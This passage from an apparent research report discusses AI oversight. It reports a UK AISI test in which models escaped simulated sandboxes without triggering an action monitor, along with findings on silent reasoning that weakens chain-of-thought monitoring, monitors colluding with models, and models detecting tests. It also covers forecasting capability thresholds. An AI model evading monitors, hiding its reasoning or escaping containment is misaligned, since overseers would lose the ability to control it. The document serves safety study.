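Monitors can watch actions instead, but models can sometimes evade them. UK AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute used a pre-release version with its safeguards off and excluded refusals, which made up 64% of that model's runs across the tests. Excluding refusals is the right way to measure ability, but if the model refused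 as often in the weakest sandbox as it did overall, counting refusals as failures would have given about 16%. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions and proposes an indicator to track each one. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which can fail if the monitor is weak or colludes with the model. When several indicators give warnings together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

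Part of the decline may be predictable. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without visible text when their base model has a lower perplexity, and therefore a lower loss. Developers can forecast loss very accurately before a training run, so they could predict loss from compute and then predict this ability from loss.

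The second step is much less certain, as it is for ordinary test scores. Some architecture changes also improved silent reasoning, so a curve fitted to one architecture may fail on the next. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows, and pretraining loss doesn't capture that improvement. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. A good test would be to register a forecast for silent reasoning before training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's loss and some of its programming results.

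Experts have already forecast the direction of change in oversight correctly, but their forecast gave no rate that a developer could use to set a date. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, concluded from 25 expert interviews and a literature review that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, had found many of the relevant properties weakening, some faster than they had expected.

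OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold that calls for proof of adequate safeguards, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to fake by refusing or holding back in conversation. But the score depends on the text and the tokenizer, so companies would need a common standard to compare their models. It also doesn't measure any capabilities a model gains in post-training.

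### Should thresholds depend on tests?

The case for tests is that they measure the actual model, including its post-training and tools, and that outsiders with access can repeat them. A verified success almost proves an ability, whereas a forecast of a particular dangerous ability can easily be wrong by tens of points in either direction. It would also be hard to justify holding back a model because of a predicted ability that it turned out not to have.

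The argument against relying on forecasts and tests is that they now lag behind the models. METR's review of the models from 15 July appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. METR estimates that time horizons double in about 3.6 months, so the best models may have roughly doubled their horizon in the meantime. Redactions and negotiations over access add further delay. Models also become too capable for existing tests to measure, and some can detect when they are being tested.

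A developer needs a forecast to decide how often to test, because better tests would not remove the delay. In the invented example, the model scored 30% against a threshold of 50%, a gap of 0.85 in log odds. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon adds 0.75 to the log odds, as in the earlier example of METR's formula, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. A new model would then reach the threshold about four months after the test. The safeguards take six months to build, so the developer should have started on them two months before it had the test result.
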